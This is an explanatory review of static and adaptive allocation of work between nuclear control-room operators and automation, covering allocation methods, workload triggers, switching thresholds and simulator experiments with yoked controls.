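# Static and adaptive allocation of function in nuclear control rooms, and the Halden simulator studies

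## Dividing control-room work between operators and automation

Allocation of function is the assignment of each task in a system to people, automation, or both. In a nuclear control room, the work is divided between the operators and the automatic systems. Designers usually set this division before the plant runs and it does not change afterward, which is called static allocation. In adaptive allocation, the division changes during operation in response to the operators' workload (the mental demand of their tasks), their performance, or the state of the plant. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), call each defined division of duties a configuration. An adaptive system switches between several configurations.

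Two bodies of research bear on the choice between static and adaptive allocation. Researchers have tested adaptive allocation directly, but mostly with students on simplified tasks. Professional crews have taken part in experiments at the Halden Man-Machine Laboratory (HAMMLAB), a simulated control room in Norway, but most of those experiments varied how much the automation did, or how much of its activity the operators could see, without testing adaptive switching. The Halden results are still relevant because adaptive allocation is proposed as a remedy for the problems operators have when supervising highly automated plants, and the Halden researchers looked for those problems in professional crews. An adaptive system also has a fixed division of work between changes, and O'Hara and Higgins advise designers to draw on research into each aspect of automation when they choose configurations.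 However, experiments without switching cannot show how crews cope with the switch itself.

### The control room and its automatic devices

A small crew runs the plant from the control room in shifts, day and night. Titles differ between countries, but typically a reactor operator looks after the reactor and its cooling circuit, a turbine operator looks after the steam, turbine and generator, and a shift supervisor directs them both. American plants add a shift technical advisor, an engineer who gives a second opinion during a disturbance. Field operators out in the plant work the valves and pumps that the crew cannot operate from the control room.

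The crew follows written procedures for normal operations such as start-up, for alarms, and for emergencies. In an emergency, the supervisor typically reads out a step, an operator checks the instrument or works the control and reports back, and the supervisor moves on. Most of the work is mental. Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) pointed out in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* that when operators act, they usually speak a command or briefly touch a control, so an onlooker cannot tell how they reached the decision or what they expect the plant to do next.

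Engineers distinguish several kinds of automatic device, and starting up a turbine can involve all of them. A sequence program carries out the steps in order, starting the oil pumps, admitting steam to warm the metal, raising the speed, and pausing at hold points. A controller keeps one quantity at a chosen value, in this case by adjusting the steam valves so that the speed follows the planned rise. An interlock blocks an action until certain conditions are met, such as keeping the steam valves shut until the bearings have oil pressure. A limitation acts when a quantity approaches its allowed limit, for instance by slowing the rise in load if the rotor is heating unevenly. A protection acts when a quantity reaches its limit, for instance by cutting off the steam if the turbine overspeeds. The turbine operator watches vibration and temperature and decides at the hold points whether to continue.

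The reactor has separate protections that stop the chain reaction by inserting the control rods. Regulators treat these differently from ordinary control systems. In describing a safety issue of the 1980s, the NRC said that plants use ordinary control systems to hold pressure and temperature within limits during start-up, shutdown and load changes, but do not rely on them for safety functions after an accident. In reactor designs of that period, automatic systems handled the first moments of an emergency by shutting the reactor down, cooling the core and closing the barriers to radioactive release, while operators handled the later removal of heat from the core.

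### How designers fix the division in advance

The best-known aid to static allocation comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control by the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues. It compares people with machines in eleven statements, which Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by NRC staff, set out in two columns. In shortened form:

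| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light and sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
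| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

To use the list, a designer works out which abilities a task needs and gives the task to whichever side has more of them. O'Hara and Higgins object that such lists are too simple and go out of date as technology improves. Some entries are plainly out of date, since a plant computer now stores and retrieves far more information than any operator can. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that the comparison may become useless as machines match people at more of the tasks in the left-hand column. Yet engineers keep using it. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) found it striking that researchers still cited the list after sixty years of proposing many other methods.

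Many designers have skipped the comparison. They automate whatever they can at an acceptable cost and leave the rest to the operators. O'Hara and Higgins describe the result as an ad hoc set of tasks that may suit neither the operators' abilities nor their responsibility for safety. These tasks tend to be hard, since they include handling events that no designer foresaw and failures of the automation itself. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions as the "classic" approach, and warned that automation may expand the problems with the human operator rather than remove them. There is considerable economic pressure to design this way. O'Hara and Higgins cite an estimate that labour makes up well over half of a nuclear plant's operating and maintenance cost, and the designers of small modular reactors hope to save money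 by running them with fewer people.

The NRC sponsored a more deliberate method, which Pulliam and colleagues published in 1983. They had earlier searched military projects, where regulations required an allocation step, and found no case in which designers had allocated control functions in an orderly way across a whole system. Their method first assigns the functions for which designers have no choice. Automation must take a function if regulations demand it, if the environment is too hostile for people, or if the required reaction is faster than a person can manage. People must take a function if it requires devising strategies, recognising trends, or weighing what events mean. The design team applies both tests to the whole plant, then to its subsystems, then to parts of subsystems, until only the functions open to choice remain.

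Pulliam and colleagues rejected the assumption that machines must be good at the tasks people do badly. Both do well at slowly sorting objects by size, and both do badly at weighing many conflicting values. The design team therefore estimates separately how well people and automation would perform each function, and plots the two estimates as a point on a chart. If only one would perform acceptably, it gets the function. If neither would, the team should redesign the function. If both would, the function goes to whichever would perform much better. When the two are about equal, which puts the point close to the chart's diagonal, the team can decide based on cost, workers' preferences and experience with earlier designs.

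The chart has no numbers on its axes because each estimate combines many qualities that are hard to measure. Pulliam and colleagues acknowledged that the method rests on expert judgment, writing that "there is no cookie cutter." They proposed a panel of design engineers, human factors specialists and experienced operators. Because each round of design involves several hundred decisions, the panel's leader would force a decision when necessary. The team then tests whether people can meet the demands of the provisional job and whether operators would accept the job as a whole. If either answer is no, it goes back a step.

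Pulliam and colleagues also saw that automating a function creates the new task of keeping operators informed about it. Their example was the controller that maintains the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in one common type of reactor. If a small leak begins, a working controller replaces the lost water from reserves, so the level looks normal and the operator may not learn of the leak until an alarm sounds. The natural response is to call for more water from the reserves, which by then are empty. Pulliam and colleagues therefore called for displays that supply the right information and tasks that require the operator to use it.

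According to Dickerson and colleagues, the NRC's guidance for reviewing function allocation was last revised in 2012, and its main technical basis is a companion literature review from the same period. They doubt that the guidance covers newer plants well, partly because some reactor designs rely on gravity or the natural circulation of coolant for safety functions, rather than on people or automation.

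### Why let the allocation change?

The 1983 method has designers repeat its steps many times, but the allocation is fixed once the plant is built, even though the demands on the crew keep changing. At steady full power, the operators may have little to do for hours except watch. A sudden disturbance sets off many alarms, and O'Hara and Higgins list the volume of alarms among the major challenges operators face. A division of work that keeps the crew occupied during steady operation can overload them in a disturbance, while one that suits a disturbance leaves them idle the rest of the time. Adaptive allocation is meant to provide more automation when demands are high and less when they are low.

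Operators may also want less automation for a time because they have information the automation lacks, such as that a pump is about to return from maintenance, or because they want to keep up their manual skills. People also differ in how much work they can handle. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, noted that a superior pilot still has spare capacity under a load that puts an average pilot at the limit, so a single fixed setting is unlikely to fit both.

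The definition of adaptive automation is somewhat unclear. Nuclear operators have long been able to switch a controller from automatic to manual. O'Hara and Higgins do not count this as adaptive, because the decision to switch does not typically depend on the operator's workload or similar conditions. Yet they count an operator's command as one way to start an adaptive change. The distinction seems to depend more on the purpose of the change than on the hardware.

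### Where the idea came from

The idea of dynamic allocation grew out of research on aircraft. William Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois, was studying people who share several tasks with a computer. *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations* (Rouse, 1975) discussed static versus dynamic allocation of responsibility, with a simulation of detecting and correcting failures. In a 1976 progress report to NASA, *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, Rouse, Chu and colleagues wrote that the allocation between pilot and computer "should be dynamic (i.e. situation dependent)".

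They modelled the cockpit as a queue in which tasks arrive at random and are handled by two very different and imperfect servers, the pilot and the computer. The textbook formula for the simplest queue, with one server, random arrivals and random service times, shows why peaks in demand matter so much. If tasks arrive at an average rate λ and the server can complete them at a rate μ, the load is ρ = λ/μ, and the average number of tasks waiting or in progress is ρ/(1 − ρ). That average is one task at half load, four at 80 per cent and nineteen at 95 per cent. A modest rise in demand therefore adds far more to the backlog of an operator who is nearly saturated than to that of one with time to spare.

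Chu's survey of queueing research for the NASA report included a result on the value of adaptation. In a system with two service channels, assigning each arrival according to the current queues cut costs by up to 30 per cent compared with conventional fixed rules. The researcher who obtained this result recommended the dynamic strategy for loads near capacity, since the gain was insignificant well away from capacity. Other work in the survey suggested that a server with a switching cost should be turned on when the queue exceeds one length and off when it falls to a shorter one.

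Rouse's group built a flight simulation to study the problem with human subjects. The subject steered an aircraft along a mapped route with a joystick while watching dials for failing subsystems, and worked through a checklist on a keypad for each failure. The group planned to vary the difficulty of the flying and the rate of failures, first with no computer help and then with a computer that intervened under a fixed policy, to provide a baseline for an adaptive policy.

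Rouse (1977), in *Human-Computer Interaction in Multitask Situations*, proposed that people and computers should have overlapping responsibilities, and used simulations to explore, among other things, the effect of errors by either one. Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, made the computer a backup that takes responsibility when the person's workload becomes excessive and returns it when the workload is acceptable again, using a threshold to determine when to switch. By 1988 Rouse was calling the approach adaptive aiding. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* reproduces his definition, which is to use automation only when human performance needs support to meet operational requirements.

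Parasuraman and colleagues quote Rouse's recollection that pilots' reactions to the idea in 1974–75 ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule"; by 1987 he found pilots positive, though still conservative. Their own report, written for the US Navy, linked Rouse's idea to growing complaints about cockpit automation, such as pilots losing track of the system or losing their manual skills. They took up the suggestion that these problems arise partly because the automation is static, and said the main reason to make it adaptive was to regulate workload. The case for adaptive automation still rested on queueing models and the faults of static automation, and they wrote that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the benefits in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit.

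### Measuring automation, awareness and workload

To run experiments on either kind of allocation, researchers need a way to describe how much the automation does. Degree of automation combines how much authority the automation has with which stages of the work it covers. O'Hara and Higgins grade authority in five levels. At the first, operators do everything by hand. At the second, they share the tasks with automation. At the third, the automation acts when operators direct it to, and at the fourth, it runs by itself but needs their approval for critical decisions. At the fifth, it is fully autonomous, and operators monitor it and act as backup where they can. The stages run from monitoring the plant, through assessing the situation and planning a response, to carrying the response out. The degree of automation ranges from low, when the automation only gathers data, to high, when it chooses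 a response and executes it without asking.

A single job can mix several degrees of automation. An earlier NRC study, which O'Hara and Higgins summarise, divided the use of a computerised procedure into fifteen functions, from checking plant values to operating equipment, each of which could be manual, advisory, shared or automatic. Researchers establish a design's degree of automation by classifying it in this way, which can show that one design is more automated than another, but not by how much. Two designs may be impossible to rank if one gives the automation more authority over an early stage and the other gives it more over a late one.

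Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of what the plant and the automation are doing and what will happen next. A common way to measure it is to freeze the simulator without warning, blank the screens, ask the operators about the state and direction of the plant, and score their answers against the simulator's record. The freeze interrupts the work, so some researchers wait until the end of the scenario, but then the questions also test memory. Others ask operators to rate their own awareness, but people who have missed something do not know it. Adams and Pew, in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, argued that maintaining awareness draws on the same limited mental resources as the task itself, so a busy operator may perform well and still lose track of the overall situation.

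Researchers measure workload in three main ways. Operators can rate it themselves, often on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales that include mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The experimenter can add a second task, such as responding to a light, and treat poor performance on it as a sign that the main task leaves little spare capacity. Sensors can also record bodily signals such as heart rate, brain activity and eye movements. Ratings are easy to collect, but they usually come after the event, and a second task would be unwelcome in a real control room. Bodily signals can be recorded continuously, which makes them attractive for an adaptive system that has to respond as workload changes, but they can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to the work.

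## How adaptive allocation decides when to shift work

An adaptive system needs at least two configurations and a trigger, the condition that causes it to change from one to another. O'Hara and Higgins count an operator's command as a trigger. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, use "adaptive" more narrowly, for automation that changes by itself, and call automation that its users change "adaptable". A finding about adaptive automation in one paper may therefore not apply to a design that another paper calls adaptive.

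### Configurations

Suppose that a crew uses a computerised procedure after a disturbance, and that the same procedure can run in three configurations. In the first, the operators check every plant value and work every control. In the second, the computer checks the values and displays the results, but the operators still work the controls. In the third, the computer also works the controls and stops for approval before critical steps.

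Some adaptive changes do not shift any tasks between operators and automation. O'Hara and Higgins cite a classification that includes changes in the timing and priority of tasks, in how the automation interacts with operators, and in what the displays show. For example, a system could respond to a busy period by holding back minor messages.

Designers can define the configurations in advance or let operators assemble them during operation. With ready-made configurations, everyone's duties are clear, and operators can train for each one and select it with a single control, but it may fit the situation only roughly. Operators who assemble their own can get a closer fit, but this takes effort, perhaps at a busy moment, and no training programme can cover every combination.

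Adding configurations also gives operators more to keep track of. Three configurations allow six changes from one to another, and six configurations allow thirty. O'Hara and Higgins cite aircraft flight management systems, which have many modes that pilots find hard to follow. They also ask designers to consider a minimum time for each configuration, since rapid changes are likely to confuse people about who is responsible for what.

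A configuration also has to relieve the task that is causing the load. Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation*, built a computer model of an operator who watches a map for changes while looking for threats in the output of unmanned vehicles. The automation could take over only the search for changes. When the extra work came from the search for threats, lengthening each period of automation from 1 to 30 seconds cut the predicted workload by about 6 points at low load, but by only about 2.5 points at high load, because the automation did not relieve the task that was adding the work.

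### Triggers

O'Hara and Higgins list the triggers that might suit a nuclear plant: an operator's command, the operator's task performance, the operator's state, the state of the plant, particular events, and combinations of these. Working at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, Le Blanc and Oxstrand (2014) reviewed the research on triggers in *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors* and judged how practical each would be in a small reactor's control room.

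An operator's command is the simplest trigger to build, and some reactor designs already use it. It needs no sensors on the operator, and designers do not have to decide in advance when each change should happen. The operator can also use information that the automation lacks. But the operator has to notice that a change would help and then make it, which takes effort.

A performance trigger uses measures such as response times, errors or missed steps. It responds to the individual, so a skilled operator who is coping well keeps the work. Its main weakness is delay, since performance has to get worse before the system reacts. Rusnock adds that performance declines under both high and low workload, so a decline alone does not show whether the operator needs more automation or less. Le Blanc and Oxstrand considered this trigger unlikely to be feasible in a highly automated plant, because the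 operator may go for long periods without touching a control, which leaves little to measure. Once the automation takes over a task, the system can no longer measure the operator's performance on that task and needs some other basis for giving it back.

Bodily signals, usually brain activity or the variation in the time between heartbeats, avoid this problem because they can be measured even when the operator is only watching. Le Blanc and Oxstrand found promising laboratory results for a brain-signal measure of how engaged the operator is, but did not recommend it for control rooms because the equipment was intrusive and the data needed intensive analysis. Signals also differ between people and vary from day to day in the same person, so the system would need careful calibration for each operator. Rusnock notes that the body may respond late, and that arousal can rise during absorbing work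 that the operator is handling well.

Sensors have become smaller and cheaper, but their signals are still difficult to interpret. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues did not use bodily signals as a trigger in a US Army experiment, reported in November 2025 in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, because they considered it technically infeasible for now to turn noisy signals into useful action. Instead, they used a model that assigned a workload score to each of 192 combinations of subtasks. The system displayed the workload of the previous 10 seconds and a forecast for the next 5. The forecast was possible because the experimenters had written the sequence of tasks in advance, which nobody can do for an unexpected plant disturbance. O'Hara and Higgins do not list models as a separate kind of trigger, since a model can help to estimate the operator's state or performance, or the state of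 the plant.

Plant state and events are easier to detect because the control system already measures pressures, temperatures and equipment status, and registers events such as a reactor shutdown. A trigger that uses them can add automation before the operators fall behind. But the plant's condition is only an indirect measure of the operators' condition. A shutdown that overwhelms one crew may be manageable for another, yet both would get the same change in automation. Le Blanc and Oxstrand nevertheless recommended event triggers for faults that leave people too little time to respond, where the operators' workload hardly matters.

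Combining triggers can make up for some of these weaknesses. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes an assistant for military helicopter crews that identifies the task situation and the crew's workload, now and in the near future, and adjusts its support accordingly. A system that changes configuration only when an event and a high workload reading occur together will make fewer needless changes than one that responds to either, but it will miss more cases in which the crew needs help. Combining triggers also makes the system's changes harder for operators to predict.

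Members of a control-room crew can be busy at different times. If the turbine operator has too much to do while the reactor operator has little, the supervisor can move work between them without changing the automation. A trigger based on only one operator's workload would not account for this option.

### Thresholds and oscillation

The invoking threshold is the value at which a trigger takes effect. It is hard to choose, partly because researchers often justify adaptive allocation by saying that workload is "too high or too low", an idea that *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* notes is difficult to make concrete. In Rusnock's simulation, thresholds from 10 to 24 gave similar workloads, as did thresholds from 25 to 40, but workload jumped between 24 and 25, which a designer could not have found by choosing a value that sounded reasonable. In the busiest case, average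 predicted workload was 20.6 without adaptive automation, 18.8 with a threshold of 25, and 16.6 with a threshold of 24. The jump probably occurred because the model gave each task a fixed score, so the total moved in steps.

Even a well-chosen threshold can cause repeated switching if the measure hovers around it. O'Hara and Higgins describe a system in which performance crosses the threshold every few seconds and the configuration changes each time, distracting the operator. They expect fast-changing bodily signals to make this worse.

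Suppose a system reads a workload index every 10 seconds and gets 66, 72, 68, 73, 69, 74, 71, 67, 62, 55, 48 and 46. It starts in a configuration with little automation and can switch to one with more.

| Rule | Changes | Higher automation in force (seconds after first reading) |
|---|---|---|
| More automation above 70, less below 70 | 6 | 10–20, 30–40, 50–70 |
| More automation above 70, less only below 50 | 2 | 10–100 |
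| Single threshold of 70, but two successive readings must cross it | 2 | 60–80 |
| Single threshold of 70, but higher automation lasts at least 60 seconds | 2 | 10–70 |

With the single threshold, the operator gives up and takes back the same work three times in a minute. Separate thresholds prevent this and still provide help at the first high reading. The drawback is that the automation keeps the work 30 seconds longer at the end than under the single threshold, even though the index has dropped to 67, then 62, then 55.

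Requiring two successive readings above the threshold delays help. The readings of 72 and 73 are each followed by one below the threshold, so the system does not shift work until it has the readings of 74 and 71. Help arrives 50 seconds after the first crossing, when the peak has passed, and lasts only 20 seconds. The one-minute minimum duration brings help promptly and returns the work fairly promptly, but the system cannot respond to anything new during that minute.

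Any rule that filters out brief changes will also respond late to some real ones. Which delay is acceptable depends on the job. In a fast disturbance, late help may be useless. During a long, quiet period, if automation keeps the work too long, the operator has little to do and less reason to follow the process.

The readings in the example are fixed, but in a real system the automation would change them. Suppose that the extra automation lowers the index by 10 points while the demands on the operator stay constant. With a single threshold of 70, a reading of 72 brings in the automation, the index falls to 62, and the work returns to the operator. The index then rises to 72 again and the cycle repeats. To prevent this, the gap between the upper and lower thresholds must be at least as large as the drop caused by the automation. Thresholds of 70 and 50 leave a gap of 20 points, so a 10-point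 drop doesn't return the work to the operator. The rule resembles one from 1970s queueing research for servers with a switching cost.

### Making the change and changing back

A change of configuration can interrupt operators even when they expect it. O'Hara and Higgins say that responsibility should shift smoothly, and that the problem is worse when a change is unexpected or happens when it should not. An operator may be halfway through adjusting a valve or have just sent someone into the plant to open one. A system that changes configuration between procedure steps would be less disruptive than one that acts as soon as a reading crosses a threshold, but waiting for the end of a step adds delay.

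Operators need to know which configuration is in force and when it changes, or they may act as if the old one still applied. This requires a continuous display of the current configuration and a notice of each change. The notice has to attract attention without causing too much disruption, which is difficult because a disturbance that triggers a change will probably set off alarms too. O'Hara and Higgins also list controls that operators may need, including one to request a change and one to override a change the system has made. If these take several steps to use, busy operators may not use them.

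The system must eventually return the work to the operator. Rusnock calls this revoking the automation and warns that doing it too early can overload the operator again, while doing it too late can cause boredom and a loss of situation awareness. Most of the experiments in Rusnock's review used the same measure to decide when to start the automation and when to revoke it. Some kept the automation on until the task was complete, and one left the operator to turn it off. One used separate limits, starting the automation when performance fell more than one standard deviation below a set average and revoking it when performance rose more than one standard deviation above that average.

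Using the same bodily signal to decide when to take work from the operator and when to return it assumes that the signal recovers as quickly as the operator does. Rusnock cites an experiment in which heart rate recovered during eight-minute rest periods but blood pressure did not. A system that used heart rate would therefore have returned work to the same operator earlier than one that used blood pressure.

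Rusnock also used the simulation to compare ending automation after a fixed period with ending it at a threshold. Fixed periods reduced workload more, while thresholds better preserved situation awareness. Most of the benefit of a longer period came within the first 10 seconds. That figure comes from a simulated operator doing short visual tasks, and a nuclear crew may need much longer to work out what the automation has done to a slow process before taking back control.

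### When operators omit an action or take a wrong one

Some triggers respond to a particular mistake instead of a general measure of workload. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, distinguished two mistakes that a computer can detect. In their case alpha, the person has not taken an action that the situation requires, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply. In case beta, the person is taking an action that does not fit the situation, such as changing lanes in front of a faster car. A control-room operator might similarly fail to start a pump that the plant needs, or try to stop one that it still needs.

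In either case, the computer can warn the person or act. Inagaki and Sheridan compared these options with a simple probability model. For the braking case, let *d* be the probability that the computer recognises a dangerous situation, *m* the probability that it recognises that the driver has not acted, and *h* the probability that the driver responds to a warning in time. If the computer's two judgments fail independently, the probabilities of preventing an accident are:

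- with a warning: *d* × *m* × *h*
- with automatic braking: *d* × *m*

With invented values of 0.95 for both *d* and *m* and 0.8 for *h*, a warning prevents 72 per cent of accidents and automatic braking prevents 90 per cent. Automatic action can never do worse on this measure, because it does not depend on the driver's response. Assuming independence may be too optimistic for a plant, where one faulty instrument could give the computer wrong information about both the situation and the operator's response.

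The model also covers cases where the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one. If the probability of this mistake is *f*, the probability of a wrong intervention in a safe situation where the driver is not braking is *f* × *m*, whether the computer warns or acts. A false warning is annoying, but sudden braking on a clear road can cause a rear-end collision. Safe situations are also far more common than dangerous ones. If danger arises once in a thousand occasions and *f* is 1 per cent, the computer will intervene wrongly about ten times for every time it intervenes correctly. Automatic action therefore needs a much lower rate of false detection than a comparison of accident prevention alone would suggest.

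For the wrong lane change, Inagaki and Sheridan considered two kinds of automatic action. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while. Soft protection makes the wheel stiffer, but a driver who is sure of the move can still complete it. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but if the computer is wrong, it stops the driver from making a safe manoeuvre. The computer is also more likely to be wrong than in the braking case, because it has to infer the driver's intention early, from signs such as glances at the mirror, and because drivers disagree about how large a gap is safe.

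In earlier driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and other colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did. The computer made no errors, so wrong interventions cannot explain the drivers' reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan conjectured that people accept a machine doing what they failed to do or cannot do, but may resist being stopped from doing what they want to do. Hard protection overrides a driver who has already decided that changing lanes is right, while automatic braking does not conflict with any plan when the driver has not noticed the car ahead.

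O'Hara and Higgins repeat this point for designers of nuclear systems to consider, but the evidence comes from drivers. Nuclear operators already work with interlocks that block actions, and they can learn the conditions for each one in advance. They might find it harder to accept a block that depends on a computer's interpretation of an unusual event, especially if they know something about the plant that is missing from the computer's data.

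### Who has authority over a change

Operators who have to ask for more automation must do so when they are already busy. O'Hara and Higgins cite earlier research in which operators sometimes skipped such actions to limit their workload, and conclude that people will not use automation if starting it takes more effort than it saves. Operators may also want to keep control, distrust the automation, or not realise that they are overloaded. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested operator choice against a brain-signal trigger. According to Rusnock, the average participant with a choice used the automatic mode only 7 per cent of the time.

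A system that changes by itself removes this effort, but the change may surprise the operators. They can become disoriented, and their performance may drop briefly while they work out what happened. Between these extremes, the system can suggest a change and wait for approval, or announce a change and make it unless the operator objects.

Vogl and colleagues compared suggested changes in allocation with forced ones. Twenty-four US Army aviators each completed four 10-minute sessions on a computer task that combined tracking a target, managing fuel, answering radio calls and responding to warning lights. In the sessions with suggestions, a switch turned red as a cue to hand over a subtask when the modelled workload rose above an upper limit, and green as a cue to take one back when it fell below a lower limit. In the forced sessions, the system made the changes and the pilot could not reverse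 them.

The experimenters paused the task and tested the pilots' understanding of the situation, scoring the answers from 0 to 1. With a plain display, the average score was 0.85 for suggested changes and 0.70 for forced ones. With a display that explained the automation's decisions, the scores were 0.82 and 0.57. Suggestions also increased trust but had no reliable overall effect on workload, even though they required the pilots to make a decision.

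For one comprehension question, pilots had to answer which tasks the automation had handled in the previous period. Pilots who had set the switches themselves would find this easier to remember, so the higher scores may partly reflect memory for their own actions. That memory is still useful because it helps operators keep track of the current configuration. The forced sessions were also an extreme case because the pilots had no override, so the experiment does not show how well people would cope with a system that acts first and lets them reverse the change.

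Miller and Parasuraman proposed another compromise, modelled on how a supervisor delegates to staff. In a delegation interface, the operator and the automation share a hierarchy of tasks, in which each large task breaks down into smaller ones. The operator can hand over a whole task with one instruction or specify parts of it in more detail. Their design, Playbook, is named after a sports team's book of plays, which lets a captain call a play without explaining each step. The prototype helped people plan missions for uninhabited aircraft.

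An operator might tell the automation to reduce power to 60 per cent and leave the details to it, or give the same instruction but keep control of one pump. The operator chooses when to shift the work, which avoids surprise, and a single instruction can cover many steps, which reduces the effort of asking. But someone has to define these sets of steps, called plays, beforehand, and operators have to know them well enough to predict what the automation will do.

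Le Blanc and Oxstrand found that only delegation and the brain-signal measure of engagement consistently improved performance in laboratory studies. They considered delegation promising for small reactors, but said that researchers still had to work out how to divide plant functions into a suitable hierarchy and show that the method works for a complex process. Delegation also requires the operator to have time to give the instruction. For faults that develop too quickly for that, they recommended using event triggers alongside the other methods.

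## Experiments comparing adaptive with static allocation

An adaptive system automates some of the work and varies how much it automates. Automation alone often improves performance, so comparing an adaptive system only with manual work cannot show whether the changes in allocation helped. To find out, researchers have to compare the system with constant automation, or with automation that changes at times unrelated to the operator's state.

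### What a fair comparison requires

In an experiment by Wilson and Russell (2007), as O'Hara and Higgins describe it, participants supervised four simulated drones and chose targets for them to bomb. When signals from participants' brains, hearts and eyes passed a threshold, the system slowed the targets, which gave participants more time to assess them, and made messages about the drones easier to reach. This adaptive help improved performance by 50 per cent compared with no help. But slower targets would probably help anyone at any time, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with the signals. O'Hara and Higgins raise the same objection to an experiment by Shaw and colleagues (2010). Students controlling drones did best when they could choose between three degrees of automation, but the experiment compared this only with manual control.

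Comparing an adaptive condition with a static one does not isolate the effect of adaptation if the two also differ in other ways. Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2012) gave drivers in a simulator either an adaptive system that alerted them when they drifted from their lane or a non-adaptive system that continuously displayed their position. Drivers kept to the lane better with the adaptive system. O'Hara and Higgins point out that an alert attracts attention and a continuous display may not, so the result may only show that alerts work better for this task.

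Switching can also affect performance when its timing is set in advance. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) describes two earlier experiments in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control on a fixed cycle. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) tested six pilots, who tracked better with a 15-second cycle than with cycles of 30 or 60 seconds. Hadley and colleagues (1998) found the same with nine participants, who also rated the 15-second cycle as the most work.

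The strictest experiments use a yoked control group. Researchers pair each person in this group with someone using the adaptive system. Both get the same changes in automation at the same moments, but only the adaptive user's workload or performance triggers them. Since the amount of automation and the number of changes are equal, any difference between the two people should come from how well the changes fit each person's own state.

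Let M, S, Y and A be the average scores of groups with manual work, constant automation, yoked changes and adaptive changes. The advantage of the adaptive system over manual work is then

A − M = (S − M) + (Y − S) + (A − Y)

M is the score for manual work, S for static automation, Y for automation that switches on and off without regard to the operator, and A for adaptive automation. S − M is the effect of automating the task. Y − S is the effect of automating it only part of the time, with switches in between. A − Y is the effect of timing the switches to suit the operator. With invented scores of 50 for M, 70 for S, 65 for Y and 72 for A, the adaptive system scores 22 points higher than manual work, but a static design would also provide 20 of those points.

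A designer choosing between static and adaptive allocation needs to know A − S, which is only 2 points in this example. Comparing the adaptive group with a yoked group measures A − Y, which is 7 points. A yoked comparison can also exaggerate the benefit of the adaptive system, since yoked participants may lose the automation just when they are busiest. Ideally, an experiment would include both static and yoked control groups.

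Favourable summaries of the research often overlook these distinctions. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites seven studies as evidence that adaptive automation improves performance, workload, situation awareness and skills. In one, Bailey and colleagues found no significant gain in performance from their adaptive system. Another, the experiment with six pilots, compared different cycle lengths. A third is by Kaber and Endsley. O'Hara and Higgins say its automation changed on a fixed schedule, and they do not count scheduled changes as adaptive.

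### Brain-signal triggers with yoked controls

Prinzel and colleagues tested 36 students in three groups of 12. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on a cross, a task the computer could take over, while counting high tones in a stream of mostly low ones. For the adaptive group, the computer calculated an index of engagement from the student's brain waves every two seconds and switched between manual and automatic tracking based on how the index compared with the student's resting average. Each student in the yoked group got the same switches as a partner in the adaptive group, and students in the random group got the same number of switches at random times.

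The experiment had two 16-minute trials. In one, the computer took over the tracking when the index was above the student's average and returned it when the index was below. In the other, it did the reverse, which gave the tracking to students who were already highly engaged. If the index measured something useful, only the first rule should help the adaptive group.

| Group | Average tracking error | Average workload rating |
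|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 8.6 | 63.7 |
| Yoked | 11.1 | 88.0 |
| Random | 10.5 | 88.5 |

These averages cover both trials, so they understate the benefit of the normal rule. Under that rule, the adaptive group had significantly less tracking error than any other combination of group and rule. Its members also counted an average of 94 of the 96 high tones, compared with 83 to 87 in the other combinations. The yoked students had the same schedule of changes but not the same benefit, which is good evidence that the timing mattered.

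Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues (2003) published the experiment in a journal article, *Effects of a psychophysiological system for adaptive automation*. O'Hara and Higgins also describe it, but credit it to "Sebok et al. (2003)", which is missing from their reference list.

The experiment had no group with constant automation, so the result does not show that adaptive allocation is better than a static design. Under the normal rule, tracking also switched between manual and automatic control an average of 69 times in 16 minutes, or about once every 14 seconds. A student can resume tracking immediately because the circle and the cross show everything that matters, which is not true of a plant system.

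Bailey and colleagues used the same engagement index with a more demanding set of tasks. Over three 15-minute trials, students tracked a target, managed fuel and watched for failures in an automated monitoring system. They also had to remember the readings on surrounding gauges, which tested their situation awareness. The automation could take over only the tracking. The analysis covered 36 students, half of them yoked.

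The adaptive and yoked groups did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management, failure detection or workload. The adaptive group detected more failures than the yoked group (87 per cent against 77 per cent) but did slightly worse at tracking and fuel management. With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

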